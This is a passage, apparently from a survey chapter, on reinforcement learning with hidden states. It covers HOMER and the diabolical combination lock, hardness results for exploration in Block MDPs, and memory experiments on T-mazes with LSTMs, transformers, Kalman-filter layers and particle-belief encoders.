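Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, built a lock of this kind and an algorithm, HOMER, that solves it. Their "diabolical combination lock" also has ten actions and 100 steps, but each step has two good states and one bad state. Each good state has its own right action, which the designers pick at random before training starts. The right action takes the agent to one of the next step's two good states, with equal probability. Any other action takes it to the bad state, where it stays.

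Because of this randomness, the agent can't open the lock by memorising a sequence. The two good states have the same correct action at only about ten of the 100 steps. At each of the other 90, a fixed sequence has at most a 50% chance of keeping the agent in a good state, so it opens the lock with a probability of around $2^{-90}$. The agent has to recognise which state it is in and choose its action to match. If it could see the states, it would need at most about 2,000 attempts, since there are twice as many good states to test.

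The rewards are also misleading. Opening the lock earns 1, but falling from a good state into the bad one earns 0.1 half the time, so an agent that follows the first rewards it finds will learn to fall into the bad state instead of opening the lock.

The observations are lists of 128 numbers, not pictures. To produce one, the simulator starts with a list of zeros, with a one marking the current state and another marking the current step. It adds random noise, pads the list with zeros, and mixes all the entries with a fixed rotation, so that no single number identifies the state.

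### Exploring needs a decoder, and a decoder needs exploring

The agent lacks a decoder, a function that takes an observation and returns the state. It could learn one from examples, but it would need them from every part of the lock. A random agent is still in a good state after five actions about once in 100,000 attempts, so a million attempts would give about ten examples of good states at step 6 and almost certainly none at step 12. To get more, the agent has to stay in good states longer, which requires recognising the ones it passes through. Misra and colleagues call these "interlocking problems" a central challenge in reinforcement learning.

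They solve it for a class of problems called Block MDPs. A Block MDP has a small set $S$ of hidden states, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and a distribution $q(x \mid s)$ over the observations $x$ that each state can produce. There may be infinitely many observations, but two different states never produce the same one:

$$\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot \mid s)\,\cap\,\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot \mid s') = \varnothing \quad\text{whenever } s \neq s'$$

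Here "supp" means the set of observations that a state can produce. Each state has its own block of observations, so a perfect decoder exists, but the agent doesn't start with it.

This makes the Block MDP a clean test of state discovery. Unlike in the tiger problem, one observation is enough to identify the state given the decoder, and the agent needs no memory. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a good decoder reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP with few states.

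The agent is also given a class $\Phi$ of candidate decoders that includes the right one. The class might contain a decoder for every possible setting of a neural network's weights. The number of attempts the agent needs grows only with $\log|\Phi|$, so squaring the number of candidates doubles that term. The agent can therefore rule out a huge number of candidates with relatively few attempts, but doing so may still take a great deal of computation.

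### How HOMER works

HOMER learns the lock one step at a time. For each step it builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that between them reach every state at that step about as often as possible. In the lock, two policies are enough, one for reaching the good states and one for reaching the bad state. Once HOMER has a cover for step $h-1$, it builds one for step $h$ as follows:

1. It picks a policy from the cover at random, follows it to step $h-1$, and takes a random action. It records the observation before the action, the action, and the observation after it. It repeats this many times.
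2. It turns about half of these records into fakes by replacing the second observation with one from a different attempt.
3. It trains a classifier to tell real records from fakes. The classifier has to compress each observation into one of a few labels, and it sees only these labels and the action.
4. For each label of the second observation, it trains a policy to reach that label. The policy gets a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise, whatever the lock itself pays.
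5. These policies form the cover for step $h$, and HOMER moves on to the next step.

The labels come from the classifier's need to judge which transitions are possible. For a move from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, the ideal classifier's output is

$$f(s,a,s') = \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)}{T(s' \mid s,a) + \rho(s')}$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of all recorded attempts that arrive in $s'$. In the lock, a cover of two policies puts the agent in a good state half the time, and one random action in ten is right. So one attempt in 20 reaches a good state at the next step, or one in 40 for each of the two. A right action leads to each of them with probability 0.5, which gives an output of $0.5/(0.5+0.025)$, or about 0.95. After a wrong action, a good state is impossible and the output is 0. The classifier can't produce such different outputs unless it gives good and bad states different labels.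 HOMER has then learned to tell them apart without receiving any reward from the lock.

The formula gives the same output for both good states because every action leads to one as often as the other, so the classifier can give them the same label. Misra and colleagues call such observations "backward kinematically inseparable" and prove that merging them does not harm exploration. A policy that reaches one as often as possible also reaches the other as often as possible.

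But the agent still has to take different actions in the two good states. HOMER can do this because its policies choose actions from the raw observation and use the label only as a target. It also learns a second set of labels for the observation before the action, and these separate the two good states wherever their correct actions differ.

To train a policy for a label, HOMER works backwards from the last action. At each earlier step, it uses the existing cover to get there, takes a random action, follows the policies it has already trained for the later steps, and checks whether it reaches the label. This turns credit assignment into a series of one-step choices. Adding an action to an old policy doesn't always work. In one of Misra and colleagues' examples, the best route to a later state begins with an action that none of the best routes to the earlier states use. In practice, HOMER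 tries adding an action first and does the full calculation only if that fails.

This process avoids the circular problem because the agent never has to get through the whole lock by luck. One attempt in 20 gives an example of a good state at the next step, whether that is step 5 or step 95. After the last step, HOMER uses its covers to train one more policy to maximize the real reward.

Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, HOMER's policies reach each state at least half as often as the best possible policy for reaching it, and that its final policy is close to optimal. The number of attempts needed is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, and doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. The proof assumes that for each state, some policy reaches it with at least a minimum probability, which is one half in the lock. The guarantee is very loose.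 Even with only three states per step, the formula gives about a trillion attempts for this lock, before including constants and logarithmic factors.

### The lock experiments

Misra and colleagues ran HOMER and five other methods on locks of up to 100 steps. They gave each method at most 10 million attempts and counted a lock as solved if the policy earned at least half of the best possible reward.

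| Method | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| A2C and PPO, two standard deep learning methods | 3 steps |
| A2C and PPO with a bonus for novelty | 25 steps |
| PCID, an earlier algorithm for Block MDPs | None |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

A2C and PPO learned to collect the small rewards for failing. The novelty bonus, called random network distillation, helped a lot. It trains one network to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights, and rewards the agent for observations on which the imitation is poor, which tend to be unfamiliar ones. But in the 100-step lock, even the best agent with the bonus stopped exploring properly from step 28, compared with step 5 for plain PPO.

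PCID's failure is more informative, because it also learns states and explores step by step. It learns its labels by predicting the previous label and action from the current observation, so it too merges the two good states. The merged label is enough to recognise progress, but PCID, unlike HOMER, also uses the label to choose actions. It therefore has to take the same action in both good states, even when they need different ones.

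HOMER also recovered the lock's structure almost perfectly, wrongly merging two states only once in 100 steps. At steps where both good states had the same correct action, it rightly merged them, since nothing the agent could do would tell them apart.

HOMER had some advantages. A linear function can undo the rotation in the observations, and Misra and colleagues gave HOMER linear decoders and linear policies. HOMER also learned a separate decoder for each step, which suits a lock that moves forward one step at a time. The experiment shows that an agent can overcome the circular problem, but not that HOMER would work as well on camera images.

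### Other ways to learn the states

Misra and colleagues also show that some common methods for learning states can fail even on tiny Block MDPs. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an observation and then tries to reconstruct it. Suppose each observation contains many random bits and one bit that identifies the state, and that one state occurs 90% of the time. Without storing anything, the autoencoder can predict the state bit correctly 90% of the time but each random bit only half the time. If it has room for only one bit, it therefore reconstructs more of the observation by storing one of the random bits instead of the state bit.

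Some curiosity-based methods instead learn to predict which action the agent has just taken. This can merge two states if the same action leads to both from different places. If HOMER used the resulting state labels, it might train a policy that always goes to one of the merged states and never visits the other. These examples show that a representation can do well on its own training task and still be useless for exploration, though they don't rule out the methods in general.

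Later algorithms removed HOMER's requirement that some policy can reach each state with a minimum probability. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) presented one of them, BRIEE, which learns all the steps together. One part searches for facts about the next observation that the current features can't predict, and another improves the features until they can. BRIEE then gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in each estimated state. It solved the 100-step lock in fewer attempts than HOMER.

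BRIEE's guarantee requires 16 times as many attempts each time the policy's allowed error is halved. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) introduced MusIK, an algorithm that reduces this factor to four, the best possible rate. MusIK learns to predict an action from the observation before it and a later observation, which may come many steps afterward. In the paper's validation experiment, it did at least as well as HOMER and BRIEE.

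### Prediction alone is not enough

All these guarantees assume that the agent can solve certain prediction problems, such as HOMER's task of spotting fakes. Theorists call a program that solves such a problem an oracle. In practice the oracle is a neural network, which often works well, though nobody can prove that it will. This assumption raises the question of whether an agent that predicts well can always explore efficiently.

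Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, show under assumptions from cryptography that a prediction oracle isn't always enough to make learning in a Block MDP efficient. Their oracle solves the most natural prediction problem. Given observations with noisy labels that depend only on the hidden state, it learns to predict the labels of new observations. For any polynomial factor, there are Block MDPs in which exploring takes longer than predicting by at least that factor. There are also Block MDPs in which an agent that seeks rewards needs exponential time to find a good policy, even with this oracle, unless the oracle is exponentially accurate.

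A simplified two-step example from their paper shows why. The hidden state is one bit, and the agent can flip it or leave it alone. To make sure the bit ends up as 0, the agent has to know what it was. Each observation contains a random string of bits and one extra bit. The extra bit gives the parity of a secret selection from the string, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of ones. The simulator flips this bit if the hidden state is 1, then flips it again at random almost half the time. (An encrypted copy of the hidden bit ensures that a perfect decoder exists.)

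A learner with perfect labels knows the hidden bit and can remove its effect, which leaves a noisy reading of the secret parity. Suppose this reading is correct 51% of the time. An exploring agent has no labels. It can cancel out the hidden bit by comparing the two observations from the same attempt, but this combines their noise, and the result is correct only 50.02% of the time. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to find the secret selection grows faster than any polynomial as the noise approaches one half, so the exploring agent has the harder problem. The full proof extends this idea to longer tasks.

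The difficulty comes from having to learn the decoder without labels. It is separate from the PSPACE-hardness of planning in a POMDP, because planning in a Block MDP is easy once the agent has the decoder. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that a learner that can see the hidden states during training has a provable computational advantage.

Golowich and colleagues list some simpler cases where the oracle is enough: tasks with only one step, those where the agent already has data from everywhere, and those where actions have no random effects. The simple lock at the start of this section belongs to the last group, even when the agent sees it through images. The harder lock doesn't, because its correct actions lead to one of two states at random.

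Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, show that the stronger oracle must handle labels that depend on the hidden states behind a pair of observations rather than a single observation. They prove that, under a mild condition on the class of decoders, solving this problem is both necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration in Block MDPs. HOMER's classifier also works on pairs, so its training task was close to the minimum required. Their simplified version of HOMER does not require a minimum probability of reaching each state.

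They also found that the simpler oracle is enough again if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and try another action from there. This is often possible in a simulator but usually not with a robot.

### Hiding the states of a larger problem

The number of attempts in HOMER's guarantee grows with the number of hidden states, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few of them. Many problems have far too many states to visit, and an agent relies on some regularity instead, such as a simple formula for the value of each state. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a problem that is easy to learn with visible states stays easy when the agent must also learn a decoder. The paper allows the number of attempts to grow polynomially with the difficulty of the visible problem and with $\log|\Phi|$.

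For most of the regularities that theorists have studied, the answer is no. The main counterexample uses a set of $N$ binary trees with $N$ leaves each. The agent starts at the root of a random tree and gets a reward only if it reaches the leaf whose number matches the tree's. If it can see the tree's number, it has nothing to learn and can walk to the matching leaf. The problem becomes hard when all the tree numbers it sees are shifted by the same unknown amount. With 1,024 trees, the agent makes only ten left-or-right choices per attempt, but there are 1,024 possible shifts. The trees look alike apart from their numbers, so moving through them reveals nothing about the shift. The agent has to try the shifts almost one by one, even if it knows how every action works.

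This doesn't contradict HOMER's guarantee, because the trees together have over a million leaves and HOMER's bound allows many attempts when there are that many states. But it shows that an agent can't always learn a decoder first and then apply a method that works for visible states, since learning the decoder may be the entire difficulty.

Amortila and colleagues found that whether a problem stays easy when its states are hidden depends roughly on the kind of regularity it has. Regularities in how states follow one another sometimes still help, since the agent can observe their effects before it finds any reward. Regularities in the values of states mostly don't help, because the agent has to identify the states well before it can use these regularities, and they give it too little information to do that.

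They also give two conditions under which any efficient method for visible states can be converted into one for hidden states. One is that the agent sees the true states during training, though not afterwards. The other is that it can learn a model whose compressed states predict the next compressed states well, which requires stronger assumptions about the models available to it.

### Locks that no single image reveals

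A photograph of a real lock may not show the position of its internal parts, so one observation may not be enough to identify the state. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) study this harder problem in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*. They were inspired by an earlier robot that worked out how a cabinet was locked by moving its parts. Their agent knows the possible actions and observations, but not how many states there are or what they do.

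The method acts at random for a long time and builds a table of how often each short past sequence comes before each short future sequence. Under its assumptions, the rank of this table (the number of independent patterns in it) equals the number of hidden states. Further algebra recovers the transition and observation probabilities. The method can recover the complete tiger problem from a record of actions, sounds and rewards.

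When several states produce the same observations as each other whichever action the agent takes, the method can identify them only as a group. To show that this limit is unavoidable, Shaw and colleagues construct two POMDPs that work differently internally but produce the same observations under every sequence of actions.

Their method discovers states but doesn't solve the exploration problem. It assumes that random actions keep bringing the agent back to every state, but this would take far too long in the 100-step lock. HOMER has the opposite limitation, since it explores well but requires that each observation be enough to identify the state.

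### Are locks too artificial?

In most tasks, an agent can recover from one mistake, and a partial success often looks different from a failure. Random actions may then produce enough data to learn the hidden states. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes work in which clustering recovers the states from random exploration, provided the problem has a suitable structure. The novelty bonus also did far better than a worst-case analysis would suggest, solving 25-step locks that a random agent would open once in $10^{25}$ attempts.

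A similar objection applies to the hardness proofs, because natural images don't contain encrypted messages. Golowich and colleagues reply that their approach is more realistic than most worst-case theory. Ordinary hardness proofs for Block MDPs make prediction intractable, although neural networks often solve prediction problems in practice. Golowich and colleagues instead compare exploration with prediction, which isolates the difficulty that would remain even if prediction were easy. This is a good reason to treat exploration as a separate problem, but it doesn't show how often the hard cases occur outside cryptography.

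Random exploration would work on a 100-step lock only if most actions at each step were safe. If nine of the ten actions were safe, a random agent would survive all 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts, which is feasible in a fast simulator. If five were safe, it would survive about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A task can therefore have many more safe actions than the lock and still be too hard for random exploration, as long as it requires a long run of good actions. Tasks with several subgoals can require such runs too. But a real task may give the agent useful clues along the way, and Misra and colleagues left tests of HOMER on realistic problems to future work.

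## Mazes with a cue to remember: training memory instead of searching for states

HOMER needed no memory, because every observation of the lock was enough to identify its state. In many tasks, the agent has to remember an important observation from long ago. U-Tree and Hutter's program searched for rules about what to remember. The alternative is to give a neural network some memory and train it to collect reward. The network learns through this training what to store. Nobody specifies the states, and the program never outputs a list of them.

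### One bit and a long corridor

The standard test is the T-maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the other end. It can't see the sign from anywhere else. Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the agent three sensors that read 011 or 110 at the sign, 101 in the corridor and 010 at the junction. The reward is 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and either ends the episode. Standing still also gives a reward of −0.1.

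The agent has to remember only one bit, but for the whole length of the corridor. Bakker doubted that McCallum's variable-length histories would help, because they start empty and grow one step at a time. In a 50-step corridor, the first 49 extensions bring no benefit.

Bakker used a recurrent network instead, which reads one observation at a time and keeps a vector of numbers from step to step. Engineers usually call this vector the network's hidden state, although it belongs to the agent and not to the environment, so "memory" is a less confusing name. At each step the network computes

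$$m_t = u(m_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the memory, $a_{t-1}$ the last action and $o_t$ the new observation. (Bakker's network read only the observations.) The belief update has the same form, but it uses known probabilities, while $u$ is a function with adjustable weights that start out random.

Suppose the network ignores the sign. Whichever way it turns, it gets 4 half the time and -0.1 the other half, so its best estimate of the reward is 1.95, which is off by 2.05 every time. Training sends this error back through each step in the corridor and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In an ordinary recurrent network, each step back multiplies the error by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, half a percent of the error is left after 50 steps, and the network learns almost nothing about the sign. If it is 1.1, the error grows more than a hundredfold and training becomes unstable.

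A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, avoids this with special memory cells:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of a cell and $g_t$ is new content. The "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. To remember the sign, the network can open the input gate $i_t$ at the start and store, say, +1 for north and -1 for south. In the corridor it keeps the input gate closed and the forget gate $f_t$ close to 1. A third gate lets the rest of the network read the cell at the junction. Errors are multiplied by $f_t$ at each step back through the cell, so they hardly shrink while that gate stays near 1.

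Bakker's LSTM learned the maze in all ten runs at every corridor length up to 50, and its success rate declined gradually from there to 70, the longest corridor tested. An ordinary recurrent network failed at much shorter lengths. A lookup table with a single memory bit that the agent could switch on and off did worst of all, even though the task requires only one bit of memory. The agent had trouble learning what to store, and Bakker suggests that the table did badly because it never computes how past events affect performance.

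The LSTM also needed help with exploration. An agent that picks among the four moves at random takes about 5,100 steps on average to get through a 50-step corridor, and by then its history is a jumble. Bakker therefore trained a second network to predict where the value estimates were unreliable, and had the agent explore more in those places. Bakker calls this mechanism "crucial". With it, the agent learned to walk straight down the corridor and experiment at the junction.

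### Memory length and credit length

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separated two difficulties that Bakker's maze combines. Memory length is the number of recent steps that a policy has to take into account. Credit length is how far ahead one has to look before the best action pays off. More exactly, let $G_n(h,a)$ be the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent has history $h$, takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The credit length at $h$ is the smallest $n$ at which the best action $a^*$ is already ahead:

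$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a)\ \text{for every worse action } a\,\}$$

They built two T-mazes that differ by one cell. In the passive maze, the agent starts at the sign and gets a small penalty for any step that leaves it behind schedule. For an episode of $T$ steps, the memory length is $T$ but the credit length is 1, because every mistake is penalized immediately. In the active maze, the sign is one cell to the left of the start. An agent that skips it loses no reward until the last step, when it picks the right goal half the time instead of always, so the memory length and the credit length are both $T$.

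Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers, the networks used in modern language models. A transformer keeps the observations in its context window and, at each step, computes how much weight to give each one. At the junction it can read the sign directly, however long the corridor is. This amounts to using the full history as the state, which Hutter had called sufficient but not very useful. It works here because the network can learn to put nearly all the weight on the sign, so histories that differ only in the corridor lead to the same action. The drawback is that computation grows with the square of the window's length.

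In the passive maze, transformers solved every length up to 1,500 steps. LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than a memoryless agent that walks to the junction and guesses. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. Transformers were better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped up to that length but not beyond it.

Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. The transformers could remember for 250 steps, and they reached the junction, so neither memory nor exploration seems to explain the failure. The conclusion is still open to some doubt, because the agent sees the sign in every episode of the passive maze, but in the active maze it sees the sign only if it happens to go left. Going left has no value until the network can use the sign, and the network gets little practice at using it until the agent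 goes left often. This circular problem, similar to the one in the combination lock, could slow learning even with a better method of assigning credit.

Transformers also needed more experience than LSTMs on most of the robot-control tasks tested, in which the agent has to infer a missing velocity or position from the last few observations.

### Longer corridors and changing signs

The corridors have become much longer since then. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, report 100% success in corridors of up to a million steps. Their transformer cuts the history into short segments and keeps a fixed number of memory slots in each layer. After each segment it writes to one slot. It fills empty slots first, then updates whichever one has gone longest without a change by mixing new content into the old:

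$$m_{\text{slot}} \leftarrow \lambda\, m_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\, m_{\text{slot}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a slot still holds 35% of its original content after ten such updates. With more slots, each one changes less often, so a cue lasts longer.

But ELMUR learns by imitation. Its training data show the correct turn for each sign, so the network never has to work out from a reward which earlier step mattered. The million-step record is for how far back the network can remember, and it doesn't measure how far back it can assign credit. The wrong kind of memory can also fail over short distances. In an experiment from *Decision Titan* (2026), a standard transformer with a window of five steps fails a T-maze in which the cue lies six steps back. Adding a memory that keeps learning while the agent acts lets the transformer solve it.

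Training a purely recurrent memory over such distances is still difficult. *Memo* (2025) describes a network that passes a single running summary from one segment to the next. In a corridor of 2,000 steps, the network never held a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row.

Remembering forever is also the wrong policy if the cue changes. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that each begin with a new sign. The agent has to overwrite the old sign every time. *ALER* (2026) gives success rates for corridors of two to five steps:

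| Corridors in a row | LSTM | S5 | GTrXL | A coin toss at each junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

GTrXL, a transformer adapted to reinforcement learning, did about as well as guessing. S5 is a linear recurrent network, which updates its memory with a simple linear formula, so a computer can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. This result reverses the ranking from Ni and colleagues' experiment, although the corridors here are hundreds of times shorter and the transformers differ in design. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that transformers have had a more modest effect in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. It attributes this to the computation they require and their lack of recurrence, and offers a theoretical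 explanation of why linear recurrent networks track states well.

The single T-maze no longer distinguishes networks with good memory from those with mediocre memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) tested recurrent networks whose memory is a vector of complex numbers. Each memory update rotates this vector without changing its length, which keeps the gradients from vanishing or exploding during training. They lengthened the corridor from the 10 steps used in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) to 75. Their networks and the GRU, a standard recurrent network, all reached similar returns.

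The difference between the networks appeared on RockSample, where a rover checks rocks with a sensor that gets less accurate with distance and has to combine several readings to decide which rocks are worth collecting. On an 11-by-11 grid, the best complex-valued network earned roughly twice as much reward as the GRU. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tuned the settings of their own networks but took the GRU's from the benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. Still, RockSample requires an agent to weigh evidence about many uncertain facts, unlike the T-maze, where it only has to remember one certain fact.

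### What the memory contains

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured what recurrent networks store in memory, which a high return doesn't reveal. They trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning on T-mazes and other tasks. The networks received only observations, actions and rewards. The researchers had the full model of each task, so they could compute the correct belief at every step and check how much of it was in the network's memory.

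Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. To estimate it, they trained a separate network $F$ to give high scores to genuine pairs of memory $m$ and belief $b$ from the same moment, and low scores to pairs from different moments. HOMER's classifier learned to spot fakes in much the same way. The scores give a lower bound on the information:

$$I(m;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[F] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\!\left[e^{F}\right]$$

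A T-maze with a 50-step corridor has 102 states before the final turn, one for each combination of 51 positions and two signs. If the agent visits them equally often, the belief contains $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best networks captured about 6.5 of these bits. With a 100-step corridor, they captured about 7.0 of 7.66. So the networks recovered nearly the whole hidden state, although they were never given it during training.

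Networks with more of this information tended to get higher returns. In the shorter maze, the correlation between information and return was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. The correlation fell to 0.53 in the longer maze and to 0.55 in a version where the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time and can't be sure of its position.

Five bits is more than the one bit the task needs because Q-learning also has to predict future reward, which depends on the distance to the goal. Lambrechts and colleagues discount rewards by 2% per step, so a reward of 4 is worth about 1.46 from 50 steps away. To predict these values correctly, the network has to track its position as well as the sign. A network that only copies an expert's actions needs less memory. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) predicts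 that with $R$ possible signs, such a network needs $\log_2 R$ bits along the corridor and none after the junction. In the experiments, every successful network carried at least that much and dropped it after the turn. Training got harder with more signs and longer corridors.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the sign and the position, and less about the added variables. Hutter wanted his score to ignore irrelevant detail, and here training reduced that detail without an explicit score. But with four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze.

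One weakness of these measurements is that Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the information on histories produced by each network's own policy. An agent that never gets far from the start visits few states, so its memory has little information to contain, and it also earns little reward. That alone would create a correlation between information and reward. They partly addressed this by repeating the measurement on histories from more random policies, including completely random ones, and the information again rose during training.

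They also deliberately made exploration easy. When the agent explored, it moved towards the junction half the time, which cuts a random agent's average trip from about 5,100 steps to about 150. So the experiment shows that a network can form the right states unprompted once the agent regularly reaches the places where those states matter. Bakker's exploration network and the penalties in Ni and colleagues' mazes also served to make exploration easier.

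### Keeping track of uncertainty

An ordinary recurrent network has no dedicated component for representing confidence, but it can still encode confidence somewhere in its memory, and it apparently did so in the random-movement maze. Some researchers have asked whether a network would learn faster if the confidence calculation were built in.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, put a Kalman filter inside the network. A Kalman filter is the belief update for quantities that change linearly and have bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. It stores an estimate $x$ and its variance $P$, a measure of uncertainty. With a single quantity, the prediction step is

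$$x \leftarrow A x + B u, \qquad P \leftarrow A^2 P + Q$$

where $u$ is the input, $A$ and $B$ describe how the quantity changes, and $Q$ is the uncertainty that each step adds. When a reading $w$ with noise variance $R$ arrives, the filter corrects the estimate:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + K(w - x), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P$$

If $P$ and $R$ are both 1, the gain $K$ is one half, so the estimate moves halfway to the reading and the variance drops to 0.5. A second reading with the same $R$ moves the estimate only a third of the way, because the variance is now lower. With a poor sensor, where $R = 9$, the first reading moves the estimate only a tenth of the way.

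Luis and colleagues use many such filters side by side and train them with the rest of the network to maximize reward. The quantities the filters track have no fixed meaning, so the network still has to learn which ones are useful. In comparisons with GRUs, transformers and deterministic state-space models, the Kalman layers did best in tasks where the agent has to reason about its uncertainty. In one such task, a simplified chatbot has to decide whether to ask another question or recommend a restaurant.

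A smaller experiment found hardly any benefit. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) modifies RWKV, a recurrent design that trains in parallel like a transformer, so that the policy receives a running average and a running measure of uncertainty instead of one unlabelled summary. The pilot study used a simplified imitation of RWKV on a task much like the tiger problem. Each episode has a hidden label of +1 or -1, and each reading equals the label plus noise. The noise level varies between episodes. The reward is -0.05 for waiting, +1 for a correct guess and -1 for a wrong one.

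| Policy | Return at the noise levels used in training | Return with stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| One running summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Running average and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

Xiao interprets the right-hand column as evidence that representing uncertainty explicitly helps under changed conditions. This evidence is very weak, because the last two rows differ by less than the spread across the three training runs. The task is also a poor test of memory, since an agent without memory does nearly as well.

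### A correct belief is not always easy to use

A Kalman filter can represent uncertainty only as a spread around a single best estimate. If a target is in one of two hiding places, the average of the two may be a spot where the target can't be. A particle filter avoids this problem by keeping many weighted guesses, but it passes them to the policy as an unordered set, and most networks take a fixed list of numbers as input.

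Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, compared ways of converting the pile into such a list. They kept the source of the beliefs and the learning algorithm (PPO) fixed and varied only the converter, or encoder:

- The simplest encoder passes on the average of the particles and their covariance.
- Deep Sets and PointNet run each particle through the same small network, then add up the results or take the largest values.
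- The Set Transformer also lets the particles influence one another before combining them.
- "Gradient CGF" features are averages that lean in chosen directions, with weights proportional to $w_i e^{t \cdot x_i}$ for a particle at $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ and a direction $t$.

A leaning average can distinguish a single guess at 0 from two equally likely guesses at -1 and +1, even though the ordinary average is 0 in both cases. With $t = 2$, the leaning average is 0 for the single guess and 0.96 for the pair.

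In one of the eight tasks, a four-legged robot hunts a target hiding in one of two pairs of dens, and the other pair is deadly. The simplest encoder has no chance on this task because the dens are placed so that both pairs give exactly the same average and covariance. Stacking recent raw observations worked nearly as well as the best encoder here, so even this task did not strictly need particles. On most of the other tasks, though, the richer encoders clearly outperformed the simple ones. In an easier hunting task, the leaning averages led to success in 75% of episodes, against 58% for a related set of features from earlier work.

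The most telling task, Odd-Even, is a guessing game. The hidden state is a whole number from 1 to 50. Each reading is noisy but always has the right parity, so if the number is even, the agent sees only even numbers. Gupta and colleagues gave the policy the exact belief, with one particle for each number, so it only had to name the most probable one. Yet the best encoder reached only 57% when the encoder and policy learned from reward alone. Deep Sets, PointNet and the Set Transformer all reached 87% when they were first trained to output the probability of each number, then kept fixed while the policy learned.

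The agent had a perfect summary of its history, but a standard algorithm still missed a large part of the reward. This suggests that ordinary learning methods may not be enough even when the agent has the right states. The form of the summary mattered a great deal. The same 50 probabilities in a fixed order would presumably have been easier to use, because the policy could have picked the largest entry.

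One remedy is to train the encoder to compress the belief so that another network can reconstruct it. This raised the Set Transformer from 22% to 62% on Odd-Even but did not help consistently. In two other tasks, five survivors send radio signals, and the agent has to go to the one that transmits least often or least precisely. Reconstruction helped little there, while training on the location of the right survivor helped a lot. Such a training target can also do harm by replacing a belief that should stay uncertain with a single best guess. In all eight tasks, the agent estimated the state with a model that people had written, so none of them tested whether it could discover the states itself.

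### Copying an expert that sees everything

The targets in those experiments came from the simulator, which always has the true state. Many researchers use this more directly, by giving the program the hidden state during training but not afterwards.

One way is to train an expert that sees the full state, then train a student with normal sensors to imitate it. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions a self-driving system in which an agent with camera images imitates one that has the full layout of the surroundings. It also cites work on legged robots that uses the simulator's state to help the robot cope with the real world. A walking robot has no sensor for how slippery the ground is or how heavy its load is, but the simulator has both values. The expert learns to walk with these values as input, and the student learns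 to infer what it needs from the robot's recent movements.

This works well for walking because the student gets the information just by walking. If the ground is slippery, its feet slip, and it can detect that.

Imitating an expert that sees the hidden state fails when the agent has to go out of its way to find something out. In Ni and colleagues' active T-maze, an expert that sees the goal has no reason to visit the sign, so it walks straight to the junction and turns the correct way. A student that copies it also walks straight to the junction, where it has to guess. In the tiger problem, the expert opens the prize door immediately. The student sees it open each door half the time, and the best imitation is to open one at random, for an average of -45. No amount of memory or training data helps, because the expert never demonstrates listening. Imitation would work in the passive maze,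 where the student starts at the sign anyway, or with an expert limited to the student's observations.

### Using the true state to train the memory

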